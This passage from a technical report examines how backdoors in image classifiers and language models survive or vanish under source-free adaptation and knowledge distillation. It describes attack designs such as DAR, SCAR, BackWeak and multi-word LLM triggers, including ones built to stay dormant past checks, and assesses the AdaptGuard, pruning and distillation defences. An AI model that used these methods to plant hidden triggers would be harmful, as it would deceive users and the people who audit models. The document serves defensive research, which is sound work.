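Such errors are conspicuous only if the trigger appears in ordinary use, as a politician's name would but a faint optimised pattern almost certainly wouldn't. An attacker can also suppress the errors by training on several other tasks at once, with the trigger present and the labels correct. Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured the difference between the model's answers with and without the trigger using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. This extra training reduced the divergence from more than 0.5 in most cases to less than 0.1. ASR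 on the intended task stayed close to 100%, and the attacker did not need to know the user's task.

Source-free adaptation gives this kind of accident less opportunity, because the user normally keeps the provider's classes.

### What carries over to adaptation without labels

None of these attacks targeted SHOT, NRC or any other source-free method, and all users in the main tests had labels or the equivalent.

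| Attack | What the attacker needs | The user's training in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| TransTroj | Unlabelled public pictures and a few of the target class, which must occur in the user's task | Fine-tuning of all layers with labels |
| INFUSE | Robot demonstrations, but none of the user's | Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations, which supply the correct movements |
| P-Trojan | Clean labelled examples of the task tied to the backdoor | Fine-tuning with correct answers |
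| Dormant Backdoor | A labelled public dataset | Fine-tuning with 16 labelled pictures per class |
| BadBone | Labelled pictures similar to the user's, and the scheme that matches classes | Prompt learning with labels |

TransTroj probably carries over best. It mainly requires the target class to occur in the user's task, and in source-free adaptation the provider usually knows the classes because the user takes them from the source model. The attack also works without labels from the user. Wang and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP, where the user supplies only class names and does no training, and ASR was 100% on three datasets. With SHOT, the frozen classifier would still link the target class's features to its label. The attacker's remaining risk is that adaptation separates the triggered pictures from real pictures of the target class.

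P-Trojan's principle could also apply to source-free adaptation. Its backdoor lasts while the user trains on the task tied to it, and source-free adaptation trains on the provider's own task throughout. When a pseudo-label is correct, SHOT's pseudo-label term has the same gradient as training with the true label. But wrong pseudo-labels and the other terms in SHOT's loss could make its gradients differ from those of training with true labels, and the evidence for P-Trojan comes from language models, not image classifiers.

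Dormant Backdoor is harder to judge because its simulation of the user's training uses labels, and the user methods it was tested against differed more in which weights they changed than in what they trained the model to do. SHOT and NRC use different losses, so their updates may not activate the backdoor. But both methods are public and need only unlabelled images, so a provider could simulate them instead, though it would still have to guess which one the user will choose.

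INFUSE relies on large differences in how much the parts of a model change. SHOT freezes the classifier, but the backdoor also needs the feature extractor to detect the trigger. The extractor's pretrained layers have a tenth of the learning rate of its new layers, a much smaller difference than Zhou and colleagues found. BadBone is the least relevant to the firm's case, because neither SHOT nor NRC learns a prompt.

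A provider who only wants a backdoor to survive may often not need these techniques. BadNets, Blended and WaNet already kept an ASR above 80% in most of Ahmed and colleagues' tests with SHOT. The new techniques would help most where those backdoors faded, as they did on Amazon pictures, or where the user inspects the model before adapting it. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* presents a backdoor designed for a different case, in which the user trains a fresh network to copy the source model's outputs.

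## Distilling a fresh network from the source model

SHOT and NRC start from the provider's weights, which carry any planted backdoor, so one precaution is to start from different weights. *Knowledge distillation* makes this possible by training a student network to reproduce a teacher network's outputs on a set of inputs, without copying its weights.

Sheng and colleagues build AdaptGuard on this idea. The user runs the source model only to collect its predictions on clean target images, trains a student on those predictions and then adapts the student. AdaptGuard also trains the student on adversarial examples (covered later), and most published results are for distillation and adversarial training together.

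### How the copying works

For the firm with its unlabelled webcam pictures, the procedure would be:

1. Take a network that someone else has trained on ImageNet and replace its last layer with a random one that has an output for each of the firm's classes. This is the student.
2. Run the source model on every webcam picture and store the probabilities it gives to all the classes. These are the student's first targets.
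3. Train the student for 50 epochs to match the targets.
4. During this training, regularly mix the student's own predictions into the targets.
5. Discard the source model and adapt the student with SHOT or NRC in the usual way.

The loss in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target probabilities t and the student's probabilities q:

D_KL(t ‖ q) = Σ_k t_k log(t_k / q_k)

The loss needs no true labels, which is why the firm can use it.

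Step 4 is there because the teacher makes many mistakes. Before adaptation, Sheng and colleagues' source models with a Blended backdoor classified only 57.9% of clean OfficeHome pictures correctly, and a perfect copy would make the same errors. AdaptGuard therefore updates each picture's target with a moving average:

t ← 0.6 t + 0.4 q

Suppose the picture shows a mug and there are only three classes:

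| | Backpack | Mug | Stapler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old target, from the source model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Student's prediction | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| New target | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The source model misclassified the mug as a backpack. The student can still classify it correctly because it has also trained on other mugs, most of which the source model labeled correctly. After the update, "mug" is the most probable class in the student's training target. The divergence for this picture falls from 0.23 to 0.09, although the student has not changed. The same would happen if the student were wrong and the source model right, so the moving average can also reinforce the student's errors.

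After n updates, the source model's original answer has a weight of 0.6ⁿ in the target, which is under 8% after five updates and under 1% after ten. With one update per epoch, the student would spend most of the 50 epochs learning from its own earlier predictions.

Sheng and colleagues took the moving average from *DINE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which updated the targets once per epoch. DINE is an adaptation method for users who can query a source model through an online service but never receive its weights. Its accuracy was stable when the moving-average weight was around 0.6.

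DINE's results also suggest how much accuracy a user loses by ignoring the source model's weights. On OfficeHome, DINE reached 70.6%, compared with 72.0% for SHOT, which starts from those weights. On Office, the figures were 86.7% and 88.8%. DINE has loss terms that AdaptGuard lacks, but AdaptGuard runs SHOT or NRC afterwards, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

### How much of the backdoor is left

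Sheng and colleagues report that the full AdaptGuard method works well against BadNets and WaNet on OfficeHome, but they ran most of their backdoor tests with Blended and SIG.

The table gives average results for SHOT with these two triggers, listing clean accuracy first and accuracy on triggered pictures second. It also includes ANP, a pruning defence that Sheng and colleagues used for comparison.

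| Benchmark | Trigger | SHOT alone | With ANP | With AdaptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Blended | 88.4 / 16.8 | 86.4 / 18.1 | 85.8 / 61.5 |
| Office | SIG | 88.7 / 36.4 | 87.0 / 37.1 | 85.2 / 60.5 |
| OfficeHome | Blended | 71.1 / 30.6 | 51.0 / 26.7 | 68.1 / 51.7 |
| OfficeHome | SIG | 71.2 / 32.3 | 50.8 / 36.2 | 68.0 / 62.4 |
| DomainNet126 | Blended | 66.3 / 38.7 | 61.8 / 42.9 | 63.1 / 50.2 |
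| DomainNet126 | SIG | 66.2 / 55.1 | 62.3 / 56.8 | 63.5 / 61.6 |

AdaptGuard gives the highest accuracy on triggered pictures in every row, but it lowers accuracy on clean ones by about three points. NRC models gain at least as much in most cases. On OfficeHome, their accuracy rises from 25.0% to 50.3% under Blended and from 24.2% to 60.6% under SIG.

With the Blended attack, accuracy on triggered OfficeHome images is still 16 points below clean accuracy, though the overlay itself probably accounts for some of that gap.

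The 60.5% accuracy under SIG on Office after SHOT looks odd, because accuracy after NRC is 81.5% and both methods should start from the same kind of student. On the other two benchmarks, SHOT and NRC differ by less than two points. The wave itself is unlikely to explain the lower figure, since NRC models lose only about four points to it. Some of the backdoor may have survived in the student and faded only under NRC. Sheng and colleagues may also have made an error in their tables. Their SHOT figures for SIG are within four points of those for Blended on all six Office tasks, and their AdaptGuard figures under the UAP are identical for SHOT and NRC on all six.

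### Distillation on its own

To separate the effects of AdaptGuard's two parts, Sheng and colleagues ran three tasks without the adversarial examples. They doubled the weight of the distillation loss to keep the total loss about the same. The source models for the UAP tests had no backdoor.

| Task | Attack | SHOT alone: clean | SHOT alone: attacked | With distillation: clean | With distillation: attacked |
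|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art→Product (OfficeHome) | Blended | 77.9 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 56.7 |
| Amazon→Webcam (Office) | Blended | 90.8 | 4.1 | 88.7 | 56.7 |
| Paintings→Real (DomainNet126) | Blended | 79.9 | 54.5 | 80.4 | 64.4 |
| Art→Product (OfficeHome) | UAP | 78.0 | 52.1 | 78.2 | 47.9 |
| Amazon→Webcam (Office) | UAP | 91.6 | 74.5 | 88.7 | 71.8 |
| Paintings→Real (DomainNet126) | UAP | 78.8 | 61.7 | 80.5 | 63.7 |

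Distillation provides most of the protection against Blended. In the firm's case, it raises accuracy on triggered pictures from 4.1% to 56.7%, and the adversarial examples add five more points. On DomainNet126, distillation alone does slightly better than the full method. Distillation doesn't consistently help against the UAP, as accuracy falls on two tasks and rises by two points on the third.

The difference probably comes from which features appear in the clean target pictures. None of the webcam pictures has a cartoon blended into it, so the source model's predictions on them contain almost no information about how it responds to the cartoon. In the linear example, the student's weight for the trigger started at zero and stayed there. A real student starts from ImageNet weights and may well have features that respond to a cartoon, but its new last layer doesn't connect those features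 to "backpack", and the webcam pictures contain no examples from which it could learn that connection.

A UAP acts at least partly on features that the network needs for ordinary images. The student relies on these features to be accurate, so it remains sensitive to the UAP.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* tests the first half of this explanation on a much larger scale. The researchers planted ordinary backdoors in ResNet-50 teachers trained on ImageNet, then trained smaller ResNet-18 students on clean ImageNet pictures. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.1% in the teachers to 0.11% in the students for BadNets, from 99.9% to 0.10% for Blended and from 99.98% to 0.09% for WaNet, all close to the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

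The four channels that contributed most to the target class's score on triggered pictures contributed less than most other channels on 20,000 clean pictures. Their contributions on the clean pictures ranked at about the 20th percentile of all channels for BadNets and Blended, and below the 1st for WaNet, so the student has little chance to copy these channels.

The Blended result also supports the idea that overlay damage explains much of the gap left on OfficeHome. Distillation removed essentially the whole backdoor on ImageNet, so it may have removed most of it on OfficeHome too. However, the ImageNet students learned partly from true labels, which the firm doesn't have, and their images came from the teacher's training domain. These differences could matter.

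### Comparison with pruning

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) tries to repair the source model while keeping most of its weights. It looks for the neurons where small, deliberately harmful weight changes cause the most errors and removes them, assuming they are likely to belong to a backdoor. It needs clean, labeled images to choose which neurons to remove.

The firm has no clean source data, so it cannot use ANP as designed. Sheng and colleagues gave ANP half of the clean source data, although their threat model rules this out. Even with that data, ANP raised accuracy under the Blended attack by only about one point on Office and four on DomainNet126.

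On OfficeHome, ANP lowered average clean accuracy by 20 points, but nearly all of the loss came from the three tasks whose source domain was real-world photographs. In those tasks, clean accuracy after SHOT was between 1.6% and 3.5% for both triggers, close to the 1.5% expected from random guessing. After NRC, it was between 4.2% and 7.2%.

Because the three tasks share a source domain and ANP prunes the source model before adaptation, the collapse may be a single failure for each trigger, counted three times in the average. ANP caused no such collapse in the real-world model without a backdoor, where clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of SHOT's. Sheng and colleagues attribute ANP's problems to side effects of pruning on later adaptation but do not show how these arise. A firm would notice such a failure if it checked a few dozen predictions.

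The comparison is fairer to ANP without the three failed tasks. On the other nine OfficeHome tasks, accuracy on triggered pictures averages:

| Trigger | SHOT alone | With ANP | With AdaptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 32.2 | 35.3 | 51.7 |
| SIG | 34.6 | 47.9 | 62.6 |

ANP helps considerably against SIG but very little against Blended, and AdaptGuard is well ahead in both cases without using any source data.

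ANP does much better when the domain doesn't change. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested it on CIFAR-10, using labelled images from the same dataset the model was trained on. ANP lowered the ASR of Blended from 100% to 0.9% and reduced clean accuracy by less than two points. The OfficeHome results are therefore evidence against pruning a model before adapting it to a new domain, but little evidence about ANP as a defence in general.

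### Where the student's weights come from

The firm has only about 800 webcam pictures, far too few to train a network like ResNet-50 from random weights. AdaptGuard avoids this problem by starting the student from ImageNet weights, which already contain general features for recognising objects. The student then mainly has to learn how those features relate to the firm's classes and what the firm's pictures look like.

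Initializing the new network with ImageNet weights moves the user's trust from the provider to whoever published those weights. If the provider also supplied them, distillation would offer much less protection. The backdoor that TransTroj plants in a general pretrained network, for example, survives fine-tuning on labelled data. A well-known set of weights from an independent publisher is safer. The user can check that the downloaded file matches the published one, but this can't detect a backdoor that the publisher planted.

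Pang and colleagues describe an alternative for users without a suitable pretrained network. Their student starts as a copy of the suspect model, with some of the weights in each layer replaced by random values. It then learns from the suspect model's outputs on unlabelled images, as in AdaptGuard.

The share of weights randomised in each layer matters. Randomising only an early layer badly damaged the student's features for clean pictures but left the trigger connected to its target class. Randomising only a late layer preserved the clean features and partly broke that connection. The method therefore randomised more weights in the deeper layers.

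With 5,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, this method lowered the ASR of BadNets from 99.9% to 3.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. For Blended, ASR fell from 100% to 4.9%. A third attack, LC, leaves the labels of all poisoned training pictures correct. Ordinary fine-tuning with true labels left its ASR at 97.1%, while distillation without labels lowered it to 1.8%.

These results show that a student can lose a backdoor while keeping some of the suspect weights. But how many it can safely keep probably depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Pang and colleagues chose how many to keep for particular networks and datasets, and a firm that doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether its own choice has removed the backdoor. Starting the student from independent weights avoids this problem.

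### How good the teacher and the pictures must be

The student learns its classes entirely from the source model's predictions, so it needs a reasonably accurate teacher. In their DINE experiments on OfficeHome, Liang and colleagues compared two teachers for the same ResNet-50 student. A ResNet-50 teacher with 60.6% accuracy on the target images produced a student with 70.6%, and a vision transformer with 75.1% produced one with 80.7%. The second student beat SHOT's 72.0%, so a user who can choose between source models may gain more from a better model than from direct access to its weights. The teacher and student can also have different architectures.

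The effect of the teacher's accuracy is harder to see in AdaptGuard's results. On DomainNet126, with Blended models, the largest loss of clean accuracy after SHOT was 7.1 points, from clip art to paintings, where the source model was least accurate at 44.7%. But the second least accurate source model, at 48.1% from real photographs to sketches, led to no loss. These figures also include the effect of adversarial training, which can lower clean accuracy by itself.

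The number of pictures may matter more. In the ablation, distillation alone lowered clean accuracy by two to three points on the small webcam set and by almost nothing, on average, on the two larger target sets, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern. If the firm used SHOT's batch size of 64, 50 epochs on 800 pictures would add about 650 updates to SHOT's 200, which is little extra computation.

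AdaptGuard passes on the full list of probabilities for each picture, which carries more information than the top label. An experiment with language models gives some reason for caution. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger made of common words. A student that learned to match its teacher's full output distribution on ordinary prompts then refused 85.5% of triggered requests, although it had seen no examples of the backdoor. When the same student learned only from text that the teacher had written, it refused 1.5%. This does not contradict the image results, because the trigger's words are common in ordinary text, while a blended cartoon is not common in webcam pictures.

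A cautious user could give the student less information from the teacher. In one version of DINE, the student receives only the teacher's top class and its probability, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes. This version averaged 69.7% accuracy on OfficeHome, less than a percentage point below the version with full probabilities. Liang and colleagues were not studying attacks, so it remains to be tested whether this would stop a backdoor that the full probabilities would pass on.

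The target pictures also have to be free of the trigger. If some contain it, the source model will predict the attacker's class for them, and the student will learn to do the same. Even without seeing the firm's pictures, a provider could guess what they contain and choose a trigger that is common in them, such as a particular kind of mug on a desk.

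## Backdoors that pass through distillation

Distillation removes ordinary backdoors because the student's training doesn't include the source model's responses to the trigger. An attacker who expects the user to distil can therefore try to make the source model's responses to clean pictures carry information about how it responds to the trigger.

In the linear example, suppose the second feature equals 1 in 5% of clean pictures instead of always being 0. The student now needs the weights (1, 5) to match the source model's scores on every picture, and those weights include the backdoor.

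### Triggers that clean pictures already contain

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* applies this idea to image networks. In its attack, DAR (short for Discover-and-Relabel), the attacker searches the training pictures for a pattern that many of them already share. The attacker changes the labels of those pictures to the target class and leaves the pixels alone. If φ(x) is the part of a picture that the attacker looks at and p is the shared pattern, a picture contains the trigger when

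d(φ(x), p) < t

where d measures the difference and t determines how many pictures qualify. In the spatial version, φ(x) is a small corner of the picture. In the frequency version, it is the picture's broad, gradual variation in brightness and colour. To attack a new picture, the attacker replaces that part of it with p.

On ImageNet, distillation reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets, Blended and WaNet to chance level. It reduced the ASR of a fourth trigger, which imitates reflections in glass, from 97.7% to 0.8%. With DAR, the ASR in a ResNet-18 student of a ResNet-50 teacher was 96.2% for the spatial version and 96.7% for the frequency version. With a smaller teacher and student, the ASR was 94.8% and 99.0%, respectively.

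In the smaller pair, giving the teacher's outputs less weight relative to the true labels lowered the spatial version's attack success rate to 52.5%, though the frequency version's stayed at 94.8%. The firm can train its student only on the source model's outputs, so the student might copy even more.

The attack lowered the ResNet-50 teacher's clean accuracy from 76.7% to 73.1% in the spatial version, where the attacker relabelled 5% of the training pictures, and to 74.6% in the frequency version, where the attacker relabelled 3%. If the teacher gives the attacker's label to every clean picture with the pattern, it should lose about 3.8 and 2.3 points, close to the actual losses of 3.6 and 2.1. So the backdoor probably shows up as ordinary mistakes on clean pictures. In the firm's case, mislabelling 5% of the pictures as backpacks would more than double the size of that class, which someone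 looking through the predicted backpacks might notice.

The researchers then kept the teacher fixed and changed the pictures they used for distillation. With COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, ASR was 100% for both versions. With computer-generated images, it was 94.8% and 100%, although the students classified only about 15% of clean pictures correctly. With pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, ASR was 94.7% and almost 100% if the target class was among the 50, and zero if it was not.

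*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* attributes the zero ASR to the loss of the pictures that reveal the trigger. This is doubtful, at least for the spatial version, because its pattern occurs in many classes, so the remaining pictures should still include some that the teacher wrongly assigns to the target class. It is also unclear whether the student kept an output for the missing class. Without one, ASR would be zero whatever the student had learned. The contrast between DAR and ordinary triggers is better evidence that transfer depends on what the distillation pictures reveal.

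In domain adaptation, the provider has to guess which patterns the user's pictures contain. The spatial pattern appeared in 5% of the original pictures, but in 0.5% (frost) to 13.9% (fog) of the artificially corrupted ones. Among 800 webcam pictures, those rates would give 4 to 111 with the pattern. A change of domain could remove the pattern altogether. For example, if the most common corner in the provider's product photographs is plain white, few webcam pictures may share it.

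### Dormant in the teacher, active in the student

Some platforms check models for backdoors before releasing them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, describe an attack that is meant to pass such a check and start working only after distillation. Their attack, SCAR, uses two-level optimisation, like the attacks that fine-tuning activates, but the inner level simulates distillation. The attacker trains a stand-in student S to copy the teacher T, then adjusts the teacher to lower

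L = ℓ(T(x), y) + ℓ(T(x′), y) + ℓ(S(x), y) + ℓ(S(x′), c)

Here x′ is the picture x with the trigger added, y is the true class of x, and c is the attacker's target class. The loss is low when the teacher classifies pictures correctly with or without the trigger and the student classifies them correctly only without it.

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 teacher and trained students of three different architectures, each with three distillation methods. The trigger worked on 1.5% of pictures with the teacher and on 77% to 99.9% with the students. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, it worked on 2.1% of pictures with the teacher and on 53% to 92% with the students.

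Before training the teacher, the attacker computes a trigger that already works on a clean teacher and on a student distilled from it. This step was essential. When Chen and colleagues used a white patch instead, the attack success rate in the students was 1% to 2%, and with WaNet's warp it was 10% to 21%.

### Faint traces in the teacher's clean outputs

Wang and Zhao (2025) found in *BackWeak* that an attacker does not need a simulated student. The attacker starts with a teacher without a backdoor and computes a faint pattern that pushes images slightly towards the target class but rarely changes the teacher's prediction. The attacker then fine-tunes the teacher very gently until the pattern reliably produces the target class.

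The pattern changes each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, slightly less than the UAPs that Sheng and colleagues used. ASR in the distilled students ranged from 61% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 70% to 98.5% on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Their clean accuracy was typically less than three points below that of honest students.

The backdoor transfers to the student because the teacher is fine-tuned at a low learning rate. When the rate was 100 times higher, the trigger still worked on every picture with the teacher, but its success rate with the student fell from 97.4% to 3.6%. Wang and Zhao suggest that fast training separates the teacher's response to the trigger from everything else it does. Slow training blends the two, which slightly shifts the teacher's outputs on clean pictures, and the student copies these shifts.

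If that is right, a student should inherit more of the backdoor when it pays more attention to small probabilities. Distillation often exaggerates them with a *temperature* τ. The teacher's raw score z_i for class i becomes the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

For scores of 8, 2 and 0, the probabilities at temperature τ = 1 are 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0003, so the student learns little except the top class. At τ = 5, they are 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. Wang and Zhao measured an ASR of 21.1% in the student at τ = 1 and 97.4% at τ = 5. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a higher temperature strengthens everything the student learns from small probabilities.

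A plain white patch also worked as a trigger. After the same gentle fine-tuning, ASR in the students was between 75% and 91%, although clean pictures do not normally contain the patch. A trigger therefore does not have to appear in the user's pictures if the backdoor has changed how the teacher responds to them. Ordinary patches may have failed in other distillation experiments as much because of how the attacker trained the teacher as because of the patches themselves.

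### Distillation on a different dataset

The closest test to domain adaptation used a BackWeak teacher trained on CIFAR-10 and students distilled on CINIC-10. Both datasets have the same ten classes, but CINIC-10 adds shrunken ImageNet pictures to those from CIFAR-10. The teacher's accuracy was only 64.6% on the CINIC-10 test set, but the backdoor transferred at least as well as it did without the dataset shift. For instance, with a distillation method that copies relationships between pictures, the student's ASR was 99.6%, up from 98.5%.

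SCAR's ASR dropped more in a similar test, from almost 100% to between 55% and 76% in students distilled on CINIC-10. Chen and colleagues suggest that a student that learns less of the teacher's ordinary knowledge also inherits less of the backdoor. Wang and Zhao's result counts against this as a general rule, because their students also lost accuracy but ASR did not fall.

CINIC-10 is a fairly mild change of domain because it includes CIFAR-10 images. The students also had true labels for the new data, and nobody then adapted them with SHOT or NRC. The BackWeak result still shows that a provider does not need the user's exact data distribution.

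### Inherited backdoor or universal perturbation?

A student can have a high attack success rate without having inherited a backdoor from its teacher. If the attacker's trigger is a targeted universal adversarial perturbation, the student may respond to it only because it has learned to recognise ordinary objects.

The honest-model control that the two 2023 papers lack also works for distillation, where it is a second student distilled from an honest teacher. The evidence of inheritance is the attack success rate in the attacked teacher's student minus the rate in the honest teacher's student.

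Wang and Zhao made this comparison for BackWeak and for ADBA, an earlier attack that also simulates distillation. They reimplemented ADBA because its code was not public. The table shows the range of ASR, in per cent, across three student architectures and three distillation methods.

| Attack | Dataset | Students of honest teachers | Students of attacked teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA | CIFAR-10 | 85.4–97.0 | 89.8–96.8 |
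| ADBA | ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.8–1.4 | 53.8–96.0 |
| BackWeak | CIFAR-10 | 3.4–4.5 | 60.8–99.9 |
| BackWeak | ImageNet, 50 classes | 2.3–4.0 | 69.7–98.5 |

On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger worked better on the honest student than on the attacked one in six of the nine comparisons, so the tampering added little or nothing. On ImageNet, the trigger had almost no effect on honest students, but the attack cut the other students' clean accuracy to between 14% and 54%, compared with 65% to 77% for honest students. In the student with an attack success rate of 96.0%, the trigger raised the share of pictures assigned to the target class by only 8.6 points, so the student must already have assigned most clean pictures to that class.

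BackWeak passes the test on both datasets. For one kind of CIFAR-10 student, a − h is 93.8 points (97.5 − 3.7) under BackWeak and −4.0 points (91.6 − 95.6) under ADBA.

Wang and Zhao make the same criticism of SCAR, but they tested only a simplified version. It keeps the optimised trigger and trains the teacher to ignore it, but leaves out the stand-in student. They varied the trigger's strength on CIFAR-10:

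| Largest change per pixel value | Rise in target-class predictions, honest teacher (points) | ASR, student of the altered teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.4 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 32.5 |
| 24 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| 32 | 89.8 | 87.1 |

The students became vulnerable only when the trigger was already a powerful universal adversarial perturbation. The altered teacher had learned to ignore the trigger, and its students seem to have acquired some of that resistance. When Wang and Zhao replaced the trigger with BackWeak's weak one, the attack success rate in the students was about 2%.

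Chen and colleagues write that their trigger resembles a targeted UAP. But the simplified test cannot show that the stand-in student is useless. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing it lowered ASR in all nine combinations of student and distillation method, in one case from 86.3% to 31.4%. The stand-in may make the backdoor easier to inherit, or it may only keep the teacher's resistance from reaching the student. Testing the full attack's trigger on honest students would help settle this. Chen and colleagues list an ASR of zero for every honest model but do not explain how they obtained it. They had optimised the trigger to work on honest models, so the zeros are unlikely to come from applying it to them.

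Attempts to repair the teacher also fit the UAP explanation, since repairing a planted response would not remove a weakness that clean models also have. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which retrains a model on a small set of clean data, lowered ASR in BackWeak's student from 97.5% to 3.3%. After NAD or pruning of SCAR's teacher, ASR in the students was still between 89% and 99.9%.

For DAR, *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* relies on a different test, light blurring, which reduced a UAP's success rate from 82.9% to 25.9% but left DAR's close to 100%. DAR's triggers therefore withstand blurring, but a sufficiently coarse universal pattern might too.

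The experiments with different target classes are more convincing. DAR doesn't use the target class when it searches for a pattern, so the pattern was presumably the same each time. Across three target classes in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack success rate in the students was 79% to 86% for the spatial version and about 97% for the frequency version. One pattern could not send most pictures to three different classes in the same model without a backdoor.

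### Evidence from language models

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested six older backdoors that made Llama 2 models answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The attack success rate was between 10% and 93% in the teachers but below 6% in all the students, which learned from ordinary instructions where the trigger words were rare or absent.

The T-MTB attack uses a trigger made of several words that are common separately but rarely appear together. The full trigger seldom appears during distillation, so the teacher seldom produces the harmful behaviour where the user might see it. Each word alone still shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards that behaviour, and the student learns this shift.

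To test this explanation directly, De Muri and colleagues removed every instruction that contained any of the three trigger words, then gradually put those instructions back. The more they put back, the more strongly the backdoor transferred. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one trigger word. This is better evidence than DAR's missing-class test, because the student could produce the attacker's behaviour throughout.

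They also recorded how often the student models showed the backdoor behaviour without the trigger. The table gives both rates as percentages, for a backdoor that produces harmful answers and a harmless one that makes the model answer in French.

| Teacher → student | Harmful: no trigger | Harmful: trigger | French: no trigger | French: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Llama 2 | 5.1 | 25.3 | 1.9 | 62.8 |
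| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3 | 63.3 | 1.7 | 49.7 |
| Llama 2 → Mistral | 21.1 | 20.7 | 3.3 | 68.6 |

The French backdoor clearly transferred in all three cases. The attack success rate alone overstates how well the backdoor for harmful answers transferred. Distillation damaged the Qwen student's safety training so much that it answered 45.3% of harmful requests without any trigger, and the trigger made no real difference to the Mistral student.

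A student can even inherit a backdoor from unrelated data. Mansurov and colleagues also tested their refusal backdoor with other triggers, and with students trained on number sequences that the teachers had generated. Again, the backdoor passed only to students that matched the teacher's full probabilities, and not to all of them. These are the refusal rates, in per cent, for one such student, based on Gemma-4B:

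| Trigger | Trained on number sequences | Trained on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Three common words | 2.0 | 85.5 |
| "86465" | 35.0 | 44.0 |
| "19152" | 16.0 | 46.0 |
| "BadMagic" | 10.5 | 41.5 |

Without a trigger, the student refused no more than about 4% of requests. The number triggers transferred best through number sequences and the common words through text, as expected if transfer depends on the information in the training data. But the invented word "BadMagic" also reached 41.5% through ordinary text, so a trigger that is rare in the data can still transfer. With number sequences, the differences between triggers were much smaller for the Qwen students, and most experiments were run only once.

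Mansurov and colleagues found that broader changes pass more easily. They trained a teacher on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and trained a smaller student only on number sequences generated by that teacher. The student answered 56.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 47.4% for a student trained on number sequences from a teacher without the ARC-Challenge training. Learning the science questions probably changes the teacher's outputs on many inputs, while a backdoor is designed to change them on very few.

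### Whether shared starting weights matter

AdaptGuard's student and the provider's source model may start from the same public ImageNet weights. If that makes their internal features similar, small shifts in the source model's outputs might affect the student in the same way.

A backdoor can transfer between models that don't share weights. DAR's backdoor passed from a ResNet-50 to an EfficientNet with an attack success rate of 85% to 90%, and to a small vision transformer with 88% to 96%. BackWeak also used teachers and students with different architectures. The French backdoor transferred at least as well from Llama 2 to Mistral as from Llama 2 to Llama 2.

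Shared starting weights may make transfer easier. Mansurov and colleagues cite earlier research in which behavioural traits passed through number sequences only when teacher and student had the same base model. In their own tests with ordinary text and a common-word trigger, a Qwen student that shared the teacher's base model refused 69.0% of triggered requests, compared with 19.0% for a smaller student. For Gemma, the figures were 85.5% and 56.5%. The smaller students differed in size as well as in starting weights, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

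A controlled test would compare two students of the same architecture, one starting from the source model's original ImageNet weights and the other from weights trained separately. The firm doesn't need to wait for the result to choose a student with a different architecture or separately trained starting weights.

### How these attacks might fare against AdaptGuard

DAR, SCAR and BackWeak were published after AdaptGuard, but none of the three papers tests it as a defence. Its design gives some reasons to expect transfer and some to doubt it.

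AdaptGuard's student at first learns only from the source model's outputs, which should help the attacker. In BackWeak's tests, increasing the teacher's share of the student's loss from 10% to 90% raised ASR from 18.5% to 99.5%. But AdaptGuard uses the source model's probabilities without raising the temperature, and BackWeak's ASR was only 21.1% in that setting. However, those students also learned from true labels, so ASR could be higher in AdaptGuard.

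AdaptGuard's moving average helps only if the student has not already learned the backdoor, because otherwise the student's own predictions will preserve it.

One version of DINE passes on only the source model's top class and its probability, which would discard most of the small shifts that BackWeak seems to need. This would probably not stop DAR, because the source model's top class for a clean picture with the pattern is likely to be the attacker's. The adversarial examples in AdaptGuard might also weaken a trigger as faint as BackWeak's, but DAR's trigger replaces part of the picture and can change pixels by much more than those examples do.

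## Adversarial training on pseudo-labelled target images

A student that only copies the source model's outputs stays about as sensitive to a UAP as the source model. AdaptGuard's second part addresses this with *adversarial training*. The user alters the training images to raise the student's loss, then trains the student on the altered images so that small changes affect its predictions less.

### Projected gradient descent

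Adversarial training combines two optimisation problems:

min_θ E[ max_δ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε

The inner problem is to find, for each image, the perturbation δ that maximises the loss without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The outer problem is to adjust the weights θ to reduce that loss.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) finds an approximate answer to the inner problem. It starts at or near the original picture and repeats the step

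x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x ℓ(f(x_t), y)) )

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and the step moves every value by α in that direction. The projection Π then clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. AdaptGuard takes seven steps. With ε = 4 and, for illustration, α = 1, a pixel value that starts at 120 and is always pushed upwards reaches 124 after four steps and stays there for the other three.

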